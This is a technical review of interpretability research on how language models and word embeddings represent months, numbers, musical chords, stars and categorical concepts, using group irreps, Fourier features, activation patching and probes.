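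Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

An entry of M is positive if its two words appear together more often than by chance, and negative if less often. If M has no negative eigenvalues and the embeddings have enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' embeddings equals their entry in M. M therefore determines the shape the embeddings form.

The key assumption is that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, so January and March are linked as strongly as June and August. Karkada and colleagues found that this holds closely in the English Wikipedia. The part of M that concerns the months then stays the same when every month moves forward by one, so it commutes with the shift. By Schur's lemma, it maps each irrep of the twelve-month cycle to itself. M is also symmetric, so it cannot rotate a plane and must multiply every vector in it by the same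 number. For the plane of frequency n, that number is

λₙ = Σ C(t) cos(2πnt/12),

where C(t) is the entry of M for months t apart and the sum runs over all twelve values of t. After subtracting the average embedding, and up to a choice of axes, the embedding of month m is

w(m) = √(2/12) · (√λ₁ cos(2πm/12), √λ₁ sin(2πm/12), √λ₂ cos(4πm/12), √λ₂ sin(4πm/12), …).

The wave of frequency 6, which alternates from month to month, has one coordinate instead of two and a factor of √(1/12).

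In the seasons example again, let the entry of M be 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. M multiplies the constant vector by 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.8, the alternating vector by 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0, and every vector in the plane of u and v by 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. After we subtract the average, the embeddings form a square whose corners are √(2/4 × 1.6), or about 0.89, from the centre.

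For the months, C(t) falls roughly exponentially with the interval. In the limit of many equally spaced words, the wave of frequency n then has the amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ measures, in half-years, how quickly the link between two dates fades. The amplitude decreases with n, so the once-a-year wave is the strongest, and the two dimensions with the most variance show a circle. The twice-a-year wave is weaker but not negligible. If the link fades over about three months, its amplitude is 56% of the first wave's. It bends the circle into a saddle, which is visible in three dimensions.

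Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions were a good match for both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The word "May" was out of place in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion faded when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. The theory concerns simple embeddings, so it does not explain the match with Gemma. The mathematical argument also works for non-cyclic groups, because Schur's lemma applies to any group whose action leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged.

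### Years, which do not wrap around

Historical years form a line instead of a cycle. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the link between two years again falls exponentially with the interval, the components of the embeddings are still sines and cosines, but they no longer come in pairs of equal frequency, and their frequencies are not whole numbers of cycles. Over the whole span of years, the first component is a sine that completes between half a cycle and one cycle, and the second is a cosine that completes between one and one and a half cycles. Together they trace an open curve, and the circle of years in GPT-2 is probably such a curve. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years.

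A sine or cosine in an embedding therefore does not establish that a cyclic group is involved. The intervals between years do have one symmetry, reversal of their order. It leaves the cosines unchanged and flips the sign of the sines, so each component lies in a one-dimensional irrep. But both irreps occur many times, and the symmetry does not separate the copies. The co-occurrence matrix does, because each component has its own eigenvalue, much as the Hamiltonian separates the 2p and 3p orbitals of an atom.

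The directional view works better for years. Karkada and colleagues show that a linear probe can recover the year from a few of these waves, and that its error shrinks as it uses more. A single direction can therefore give the approximate year even though the years lie on a curve.

### Removing the months' own statistics

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from how often months appear together. They describe the test as removing all sentences that mention two months, but they actually edited the co-occurrence matrix, setting the entry for every pair of months to the value expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order.

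The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. Many words are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears more often with December than with August, and "beach", which does the opposite. If thousands of words depend on the time of year, the eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow in proportion to the number of words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects those waves. As a check, the researchers built embeddings from the twelve months and only ten strongly seasonal words, again without the entries for pairs of months, and recovered the order. They did not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen".

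The circle is therefore a pattern in the whole language. This is good evidence for the geometric claim, since the theory predicts which irreps appear and how strongly, but it is no evidence for the computational claim, because a model can reproduce the circle without doing calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly.

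### Six months after August

Llama-3.1-8B can answer many questions such as "What month is six months after August?" *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. This differs from the method of the small networks that add on a clock, which would start at August on the circle of months and rotate by six twelfths of a full turn.

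The model's errors suggest that it does not count months around a circle, where going from November to February is no harder than going from January to April. Feucht and colleagues numbered the months starting with January as 1, then added the number of months to count forward. The model was always right when this sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy dropped to 55% when the sum was larger and the answer fell in a later year.

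The model uses circles for the addition, but their periods suit decimal numbers. A Fourier feature of period T places the number n on a circle, n/T of a full turn from zero. Feucht and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found such features for numbers in language models, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle.

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Sum of the angles | Angle for 14 |
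|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 144° |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 252° |

The circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit, so 4 and 14 share the same point on each of them. The circle of period 20 puts the two numbers opposite each other. The short periods make the result more precise by separating neighbouring numbers, which lie close together on the circles with longer periods.

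### Moving sums between prompts

To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues searched for small subspaces with a specific causal role. If a subspace carries the starting month, replacing its contents with those from another prompt should change the starting month and nothing else. At the last position of the prompt, just before the neurons of layer 18, an eight-dimensional subspace for the starting month passed this test 93.4% of the time, and one for the number of months passed 97.5% of the time. Immediately after those neurons, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers found a subspace for the answer that worked 85.2% of the time. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

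They then patched activations between tasks. When they moved the answer's activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It did so about as reliably as it answers month questions without patching.

Patching in the other direction, from a question about months into an addition prompt, is more informative. The model output the sum from the months question in more than 60% of cases, including those where its answer was 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The extra 100 probably appears because calendar sums never need a hundreds digit. The model never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September but produced different numbers, so at layer 18 the model still distinguishes sums that are the same point on the circle of months.

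This also explains many of the errors. When the model gave the wrong month, patching recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases. For example, given "twenty months after October", the model could compute 30 and then fail to convert it to June.

Feucht and colleagues looked for circles of months in the five dimensions with the most variance. At the position of the month's name, they found a circle for the starting month in nearly every layer. At the last position, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. They could have missed a weaker circle outside those five dimensions, so the patching results are the stronger evidence against a twelve-month clock.

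To test the decimal circles, they trained linear probes for the sines and cosines on ordinary addition, then used the probes' directions to change the model's representation of the sum in calendar questions. Setting the angles to those for 6 made the model more likely to answer "June". The intervention worked well on average for months, weekdays and hours, but it required multiplying the circles' radii by ten and failed for some prompts, including "three months after January". The decimal circles clearly influence the answer, but may not be its only source.

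### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. They chose the neurons whose outputs lay largely in the subspace for the answer in ordinary addition. All the neurons they chose the same way for months and weekdays were among these 28. The table gives the model's accuracy after changes to that layer, for questions that count forward by at most one full cycle.

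| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition up to 100 + 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution. Accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

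Each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input. In more than half of the 28 neurons, one number depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on how far to count forward. Adding angles requires products of this kind.

The neurons also form separate groups, one for each period. A period-5 neuron responds the same way to sums that differ by 5, and its output lies mostly in the plane of that period. The six period-5 neurons write in different directions within their plane, and their combined output points roughly to the correct angle. This is some evidence that the plane is the unit, since the individual directions matter only through their sum. Period 2 has only one direction, which separates odd from even, and two neurons write along it with opposite signs. When the researchers removed only these two neurons, the model's predictions spread to neighbouring months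 with the wrong parity.

### Irreps of a different group

Each decimal circle is an irrep of a cyclic group, but not of the twelve-month cycle. Adding n rotates the circle of period T by n/T of a full turn, so its plane carries an irrep of the cyclic group with T elements. For period 2, the irrep is one-dimensional. All six periods divide 100, so these irreps also appear in the regular representation of the cyclic group with 100 elements, which describes the last two digits of a number.

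Apart from the constant one, the irreps of the twelve-month cycle have periods of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2. These irreps describe how Llama stores the months, but it adds using irreps of the cyclic groups that suit decimal numbers. Only period 2 belongs to both sets. A researcher who started from the symmetry of the question, addition modulo 12, would therefore have looked for planes that the model does not use to add.

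This partly supports the computational claim, because the model does compute with irreps of cyclic groups. It also exposes a weakness in using irreps to predict features. Ordinary addition is not a cyclic operation. The relevant group came from the way we write numbers, and researchers identified it by examining the model, not by analysing the task. Liu and colleagues' small networks learned addition with a line, whereas Llama uses circles, so their result does not carry over to every architecture.

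The weekdays fit the pattern less well. Feucht and colleagues had to assume that the model numbers Monday as 5 to match the patching results. When they used their probes to change the sum, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. They suggest that weekdays have no standard numbering for the model to learn, and they do not claim to understand the numbering it uses.

They studied only one model and only questions that count forward, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February. That last step may use irreps of the twelve-month cycle, since the circle of answers appears afterwards. If it does, the conversion is not a reliable rotation, because it often fails for large sums.

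### Comparison with interventions on the circle of months

Engels and colleagues had drawn the stronger conclusion, from their own interventions, that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in calendar questions. They used prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125. On the 49 weekday questions, Llama got only 29 right and Mistral only 31.

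The researchers used a linear probe to locate the circle in the activation at the name of the starting month or day, then moved the activation to another point on the circle. They replaced the rest of the activation at that position with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations with those for the other month or day. Using the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found worked nearly as well for Mistral's weekdays. They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that Mistral determines the day from the angle.

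These experiments provide good evidence that later layers use the plane to identify the starting month or day, but they don't show what those layers do next. A model that rotates by six twelfths of a circle would respond to the intervention in the same way as one that converts August to 8 and adds 6. Feucht and colleagues examined this next step, so the two sets of results are compatible. Their results rule out, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, the further inference that the model adds by rotating the circle of months.

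Engels and colleagues also looked for the answer at the last position. In Mistral, after they subtracted what the starting day and the number of days could each explain separately, the answers formed a clear circle. They suggested that the model might use the clock or the pizza algorithm. They described Llama 3 8B's activations for months using waves in the answer with periods of 12, 6 and 2.

With so few prompts, these waves are hard to distinguish from decimal ones. The sums in the 144 prompts run only from 2 to 24, and in that range a wave of period 12 explains about 77% of the variance of a wave of period 10. A wave of period 6 explains about a third of the variance of one of period 5, and both systems include period 2. Some of what looked like a calendar circle in Llama may therefore have been a decimal circle. The description also needed a separate term for the sum of the two inputs,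 apparently before any wraparound, which fits the later finding that the model computes 14 before February. Feucht and colleagues did not study Mistral, which may work differently.

### Training the decimal circles directly

If Llama adds with decimal circles, making those circles more regular might improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same kind of question about months, but with counts of up to 95 months forward, which lowered its accuracy to 36.3%.

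They then trained small sets of additional weights in two ways, using only questions whose sum was at most 24. The first was ordinary training on the correct answers, which raised accuracy over all the questions to 71.9%. It also made the decimal circles at layer 18 more regular, while circles of other periods hardly changed. The second method pulled the average activation for each starting month and each number of months towards its ideal point on the circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, without using the answers. This raised accuracy to 73.3%.

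Training on the decimal circles alone was enough to correct the answers, which is further evidence that these circles matter. But the more regular circles do not explain the improvement by themselves. When Todd and colleagues copied the contents of these planes from a trained model into the original, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. The training must therefore have changed something outside the planes it targeted, possibly the conversion from sums to months, where many of the original model's errors arise.

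The same study also tested Llama on breaking lines of text at a fixed width. Llama represents the number of characters since the last line break with an approximate helix. Two coordinates go around a circle as the count rises, and a third increases steadily. Removing these three dimensions made the line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. Training towards an ideal helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while training on the correct line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

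Only part of Llama's helix for this count fits the irrep account. Each additional character rotates the first two coordinates, so their plane carries a two-dimensional irrep of a cyclic group. The third coordinate doesn't fit, because each character increases it by a fixed amount, as on a number line.

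## Musical chords and stars

Karkada and colleagues traced the circle of months to a symmetry in ordinary text. Storan and colleagues proved that the same reasoning works for other groups, including noncommutative ones, and tested it on chords in Bach's music and on the stars in language models.

### Irreps from symmetric statistics

The matrix M again compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance. The theorem assumes that a group moves the words around without changing M, so that M(gx, gy) = M(x, y) for every group element g. For finite groups, it also assumes that exactly one element takes any word to any other, as exactly one shift takes April to September. We can then pick a starting word and label every other word by the group element that takes the starting word to it.

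After we subtract the average, the embedding of the word labelled g consists of blocks of the form

√(λd/n) · ρ(g)u,

where n is the number of words, ρ is a nontrivial irrep of dimension d, and u is a unit vector that is the same for all words. In a basis that includes u, the vector ρ(g)u is one column of the matrix ρ(g), so the coordinates are matrix entries of the irrep. (Irreps without real matrices need a further step to give real coordinates.) The group determines ρ, and the text determines λ and u. The blocks with the largest λ come first, and an embedding with few dimensions contains only those.

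As with the months, the proof uses the fact that M commutes with the group and so cannot turn one irrep into another. But an irrep of dimension d now occurs d times, and M can mix these copies, so symmetry alone determines only the isotypic component, which has d² dimensions. As with the historical years, M separates the copies, because it usually has a different eigenvalue λ on each of d particular copies. Each of these has its own vector u.

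Stars need another version of the theorem, because many rotations take one star to another. The rotations about the axis through Polaris leave Polaris in place, so they must leave its embedding in place too. In each irrep of the rotations, only one vector (up to scaling) stays fixed under all rotations about a given axis. This leaves a single choice of u, and therefore a single copy of each irrep, which consists of the spherical harmonics of degree ℓ. If M depends only on the cosine t of the angle between two stars, as M = C(t), then the eigenvalue for degree ℓ is

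c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt,

where the integral runs from −1 to 1 and P_ℓ is a Legendre polynomial. The first two are P₁(t) = t and P₂(t) = (3t² − 1)/2.

If C(t) = t, then c₁ = 1/3 and all the other eigenvalues are zero, so the embeddings form a sphere in three dimensions. If C(t) = t + t², the link between two stars weakens faster as they move apart, and c₂ becomes 2/15. This gives the embeddings five more dimensions, in which opposite points of the sky have the same coordinates.

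The theorem for the sphere holds only approximately for real stars, because they are a finite and uneven sample of the sky. Storan and colleagues corrected for the unevenness by giving less weight to objects in crowded regions. They chose months, chords and stars because the statistics of these families have a symmetry, and they accept that many families of words will have none. Their successes are therefore weak evidence of how common such features are.

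### Chords in Bach's chorales

*Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups* (Crans, Fiore and Satyendra, 2007) numbers the twelve notes of the octave from C = 0 to B = 11. A major triad consists of a root note and the notes 4 and 7 semitones above it, so C major is {0, 4, 7}. A minor triad uses the notes 3 and 7 semitones above the root. A transposition adds the same number to every note, and an inversion subtracts every note from a fixed number, both modulo 12. For example, subtracting each note of C major from 0 gives {0, 8, 5}, which is F minor.

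The order of these operations matters. Moving C major up a semitone and then subtracting each note from 0 gives {11, 7, 4}, or E minor, but subtracting first and then moving up gives {1, 9, 6}, or F sharp minor. The twelve transpositions and twelve inversions form the dihedral group of a regular twelve-sided polygon. For any two of the 24 major and minor triads, exactly one of these 24 operations takes the first to the second, as the theorem requires.

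Storan and colleagues counted how often these triads occur within three chords of each other in 371 Bach chorales, which contain about 24,000 chords. To test a symmetry, they averaged the entries of M that would be equal under it and measured how much of the variance the averages explain.

| Assumed symmetry | Numbers left to fit | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
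| Transposition, with each major triad merged with its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| The operations P, L and R | 19 | 0.442 |

None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 0.822. A more informative comparison is with the operations P, L and R, which turn C major into C minor, E minor and A minor. Crans and colleagues prove that these operations generate another dihedral group with 24 elements. This group acts on the same chords and leaves as many numbers to fit, but explains only about half as much. A researcher therefore needs to know how a group acts on the words as well as which group it is.

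Adding inversion to transposition lowers R² by only 0.008, but it is a small additional constraint. Transposition alone leaves seven numbers for pairs of major triads (one for each distance from 0 to 6 semitones), seven for pairs of minor triads, and twelve for mixed pairs. Inversion only requires the seven numbers for major pairs to equal the seven for minor pairs. The evidence for a noncommutative symmetry in Bach is therefore that two minor triads occur together about as often as two major triads the same distance apart. In the embeddings, this gives the circles of major and minor triads the same radius.

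### The circle of fifths

The dihedral group has five two-dimensional irreps. In irrep h, transposing by a semitone rotates the plane by 30h degrees, and inversions reflect it. The theorem predicts a circle of twelve major triads and an interleaved circle of twelve minor ones, with an offset that depends on the music.

For h = 5, a semitone is a rotation by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Triads a fifth apart, such as C and G, are therefore neighbours on the circle, which musicians call the circle of fifths. The plane with h = 5 comes first because triads a fifth apart often occur together in the chorales. The symmetry would equally allow the plane with h = 1, where triads a semitone apart are neighbours, to come first.

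In the Bach embeddings, 95.8% of the leading plane lay in the isotypic component of this irrep. The average cosine between predicted and actual chord vectors was 0.98, compared with 0.40 for randomly relabelled chords. The next two planes belonged mainly to h = 2 and h = 3, with cosines of 0.94 and 0.80. A fifth corresponds to a rotation of 60 degrees in the h = 2 plane and 90 degrees in the h = 3 plane, so the three planes represent waves that complete one, two and three cycles around the circle of fifths. The strongest waves for the months come in the same order.

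The 0.98 mostly shows that averaging hardly changes the leading plane, because the prediction uses the 19 averages from the same chorales. Storan and colleagues also fitted the averages to some chorales and predicted the embeddings of others. With 12 chorales, the symmetric version reached a cosine of 0.892, and the raw counts needed about 50 chorales to match it. With half of the chorales, the raw counts did slightly better. The symmetry therefore summarizes the statistics well, but not exactly.

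Researchers had seen the circle of fifths in learned chord vectors before. *JamBot* (2017), a system that composes music, learned it, and Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues (2021), in *Chord Embeddings*, found it in 88,874 songs from a guitar website. In their embeddings, some related chords were close together only if they were common, such as G and C, which suggests that chords are not used the same way in every key in these songs.

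Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026), in *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, tested how symmetry in the training data affects chord embeddings. They trained embeddings on Beethoven's piano sonatas and on Beatles songs, first as written and then with every sequence transposed into all twelve keys, which makes the statistics symmetric under transposition. They then measured the mismatch between the embeddings and a transposed copy of themselves. Training on all twelve keys reduced this error from 0.464 to 0.074 for Beethoven and from 0.622 to 0.180 for the Beatles, and it made the circle of fifths more regular. The design guarantees part of this result, but it is still direct evidence that symmetric data produce symmetric embeddings. The original data already produced most of the circle, so the circle does not depend on exact symmetry in the data.

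Shuffling the chords within each Beethoven sequence preserved the circle, but shuffling them across the whole corpus largely destroyed the grouping of chords by key. The pattern therefore comes mostly from which chords appear in the same sequence, and much less from their order.

Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues also moved chords from one key to another by adding a multiple of the difference between the two keys' average vectors. The nearest chord then belonged to the new key in 63% of cases for the transposed Beethoven data and 38% for the original. Each change of key has a single direction here, which fits the directional view, but transposition maps these directions onto one another. The test only moves points in an embedding, so it does not show how a network would use them.

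Storan and colleagues then studied ChordBERT, a transformer with 4.71 million parameters that processes chords in context. *Modeling Stylistic Co-evolution in Symbolic Music Heritage Collections* (He, Smirnov and Li, 2026) trained it to fill in missing chords on about 680,000 chord progressions, mostly from popular music. When it processed the Bach chorales, the average activations for the 24 triads in layer 3 formed the same interleaved circles. The cosine with the prediction was 0.91, compared with 0.29 for relabelled chords.

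This result is weaker than the one for embeddings. Storan and colleagues chose layer 3 because its leading components contained so much of the right irrep. The theorem does not cover a transformer's activations, so they replaced M with the dot products of the activations. If those dot products are symmetric, the same algebra produces irreps whatever caused the symmetry. The match therefore supports the geometric claim for ChordBERT, but it does not show that the circles come from co-occurrence in the training data.

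### Stars in the activations of language models

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the night sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. Their 188 objects were the 85 brightest stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each object's name into 25 prompts that didn't mention coordinates, such as "the closest constellation to X is".

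The activations at the end of each prompt were reduced to the four or eight components with the most variance. A linear map from these components to positions on a sphere was then fitted with one object left out at a time and used to predict that object's position. In the best layers of six models, the predictions explained 65% to 85% of the variance in position, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. This error is roughly the size of a typical constellation, which has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

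A flat star chart would give similar positions for many objects, but its edge separates some neighbouring stars. Berdnikov and Liokumovich split the distances between activations into contributions from the coordinates of a sphere and of a flat chart. The chart's east–west coordinate, the one with the edge, contributed nothing. They also ruled out a three-dimensional map of space, because a star's distance from the centre of the sphere had no consistent relation to its distance from Earth.

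They call the sphere irreducible in the statistical sense of Engels and colleagues. Its three dimensions also form an irrep of the rotation group, so the two definitions agree here, unlike for the square of seasons. However, with generic prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the eight leading components contained almost no trace of the sphere.

### Spherical harmonics in the same activations

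A linear fit to three coordinates can only find harmonics of degree 1, so Storan and colleagues examined the leading components of the published activations directly. In five of the seven models, the components that mainly matched degree 1 generally came first, followed by those for degree 2. This order was less clear in Mixtral-8x22B and absent in gpt-oss-120b. Degree 3 appeared within the first nine or ten components in three of the five models with this order. The published data contain only 16 components per layer, and the harmonics of degrees 1 to 3 would fill 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 of them, so the data were unlikely to show degree 3 in full.

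Storan and colleagues present this as a correction, arguing that the models contain spherical harmonics rather than a sphere. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the degree 1 part still gives each object's position. The degree 2 part bends the sphere into further dimensions, much as the twice-a-year wave bends the circle of months into a saddle.

The clearest measurements come from Mistral Large 2, in the layer from which positions are easiest to decode.

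| Harmonics compared with | Degree | Average cosine | With objects shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of Mistral Large 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Activations of Mistral Large 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Embeddings from four stargazing books | 1 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Embeddings from four stargazing books | 2 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Storan and colleagues searched the model's first four components for the best-fitting three dimensions, and repeated the search for the shuffled objects. They needed a fourth component because one direction mainly separates stars from constellations. Rotating the sky does not turn a star into a constellation, so the directional view describes this feature better. The choice of axes within the sphere, by contrast, is arbitrary, as it is for an atom's p orbitals.

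The symmetry is only approximate. In Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects explains 49% of the variance in the dot products of their activations, compared with 0.2% for shuffled objects. Across the seven models, the share ranges from 7% to 58%. The remaining variance must depend on something other than angular distance, such as the type of object.

Many components belong mostly to one degree, which supports the theory. If the models related stars smoothly but treated some parts of the sky differently from others, we would expect the components to mix degrees. Low degrees alone are weak evidence, because any smooth function on a sphere is approximately a sum of low-degree harmonics.

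### Where the sphere might come from

The same question arose about an earlier finding. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) decoded the positions of landmarks on a globe from Llama-3-8B, and a commenter suspected that simple associations between the names of nearby places would be enough to produce this result.

To test this for stars, Storan and colleagues needed text that mentions neighbouring stars together. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, the correlation between M and the cosine of the angle between objects was only 0.01, partly because names such as Peacock and Mimosa usually don't refer to stars. So they searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which this correlation was statistically significant. These four books contain about 131,000 words and mention 39 objects often enough to use.

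The cosine of 0.55 from these books is partly due to how they were selected. They were chosen for a correlation between M and the cosine of the angle, which is the pattern that produces degree 1, so they were likely to show a sphere. The selection affects degree 2 less directly, but the degree 2 result was only slightly better than chance.

Storan and colleagues argue that the books give a fainter sphere than the model because they contain so little text. They simulated larger collections in which co-occurrence depended only on angle, and matched the model's 0.92 with 32 to 64 times as much text, or roughly four to eight million words. A large model could easily have been trained on that much writing about stars. But the simulation assumes the symmetry, so it shows only that co-occurrence could explain the sphere.

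It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for. Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked the reasoning models for the coordinates of stars and other objects, and the models placed most of them within one degree, far more precisely than the sphere does. One of these models was gpt-oss-120b, in which the sphere is barely detectable. The models may simply recall memorised coordinates.

The model could still use the sphere to answer questions about which objects are close together, since those prompts elicit it. One could test this by rotating the sphere within the activations for a star and checking whether the model then names a constellation near the new position. For ChordBERT, the equivalent test would be whether turning the circle of fifths by 30 degrees moves all the predicted chords by a fifth. Neither Berdnikov and Liokumovich nor Storan and colleagues report such an intervention, so the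 computational claim remains untested for both stars and chords.

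## Concepts without an evident symmetry, and the linear representation hypothesis

A calendar shift turns each month into another month, but no comparable transformation is apparent for truth, refusal or being an animal. Most of what a language model encodes is probably more like these concepts than like the months. The account of features as directions has its most detailed results for concepts like these, so the general claim that irreps are the units of all features is weakest for them.

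### Categories as vectors

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied categories in the last layer of the language model Gemma-2B. This layer holds one fixed vector for each word, and the word's logit is the dot product of that vector with the activation. Adding a vector v to the activation therefore changes each word's logit by the dot product of v with the word's vector.

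Park and colleagues require that the vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "robin". Those odds depend only on the difference between the two logits, so the vector must have the same dot product with both words. In this sense, both count equally as animals. With a suitable choice of origin, the vector's dot product with every word outside the category is zero. The size of its dot product with words in the category then gives the vector a definite length as well as a direction.

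The vector for a general concept is therefore perpendicular to the difference between it and a more specific concept, and to the difference between two specific concepts. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for animal, (1, 1, 0) for mammal and (1, 0, 1) for bird. The difference between mammal and animal is (0, 1, 0), and the difference between bird and mammal is (0, −1, 1). Both are perpendicular to the animal vector. The mammal and bird vectors are only 60 degrees apart because they share the animal component. The vectors for four alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, are the corners of a tetrahedron.

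Park and colleagues ran their tests on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining words onto it. The theory predicts a scaled projection of 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members came out near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the values for held-out members also fell to about 0.

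They also added the difference between the animal and plant vectors to the activation. This raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the logits of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06 on average, although individual pairs varied by about 1.2. This is weaker evidence than patching in earlier layers, because the change in the last layer is a dot product of fixed vectors. It is therefore the same for every input and does not test how the model arrives at the category.

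### Are the right angles meaningful?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) found the same right angles and corner shapes for categories made of random words, and even for word vectors from an untrained model. It attributes this to whitening, which Park and colleagues apply to the word vectors beforehand. Whitening rescales the vectors so that they have equal variance in every direction, which makes most of them nearly perpendicular.

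Suppose six words have perpendicular vectors a to f of length 1, and we represent a category containing a, b and c by their average. The average has a dot product of 1/3 with both a and itself, so it is perpendicular to the difference between a and the average. This holds even if the three words have nothing in common. Real models have more words than dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular. But two random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048-dimensional activation space are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine that is typically about 0.02.

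Park and colleagues replied with additional controls. Pairing each category with a random parent gave cosines far from zero, so a large number of dimensions alone does not explain the right angles. Shuffled word vectors did reproduce them, but only because every word in the specific category also belongs to the general one, as in the example with a, b and c. They then estimated each category from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, which breaks this overlap. The right angles remained for the real word vectors, while the shuffled ones gave cosines of about −0.2. The right angles therefore reflect meaning to some extent, but a plot of perpendicular vectors is poor evidence of this without such a control.

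The method requires concepts that single words can express, and Golechha and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to apply it to truthfulness. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extend the search to multi-word names, such as Babe Ruth for the category "baseball player". They fit a linear map from the name's activation in an earlier layer to the category's activation in a later one.

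### How many features fit into a layer

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature vectors aᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that the dot product of the activation with a probe vector bᵢ also gives each feature's strength to within a small error ε.

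Suppose a layer represents m features, of which at most k are active in any one text. If a decoder can use any algorithm, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough. If it can only take dot products, the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) neurons, and on the order of k² log m are enough.

The square comes from interference. The probe for one feature also picks up a contribution bᵢ · aⱼ from every other active feature j, so with k active features each of these dot products must stay below about ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest dot product is roughly √(log m / d), so d must exceed about k² log m / ε². Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles this bound, but going from 10 active features to 20 quadruples it. A layer can store very many features if few are active at once. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe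 does not change the bound much.

The theorem also allows features to be stored with vectors that are strongly correlated with one another. A feature's vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probes, but not to their vectors.

These bounds count coordinates, so they can apply to planes as well as to directions. A month in a plane uses two active coordinates, while a month with its own direction uses one. Giving the months twelve separate directions increases m, but the bounds depend on m only through its logarithm. On this rough count, if saving neurons were all that mattered, a network would give each month its own direction. Models put the months on a circle, and the statistics that Karkada and colleagues found in ordinary text are a more likely reason for this than saving neurons.

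### Testing the atomic theory

The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues assumes that there is a dictionary of feature directions, which they call atoms. To test this assumption, they prove a result they call the recovery principle. When the atoms are ranked by how often they are active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms after the first m. A dictionary of m directions trained close to the optimum, with the right limit on how many directions it uses per text, recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times T(m). For example, if frequencies fall as the inverse square of the rank, the guaranteed number of atoms grows as √m. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the recovery principle guarantees.

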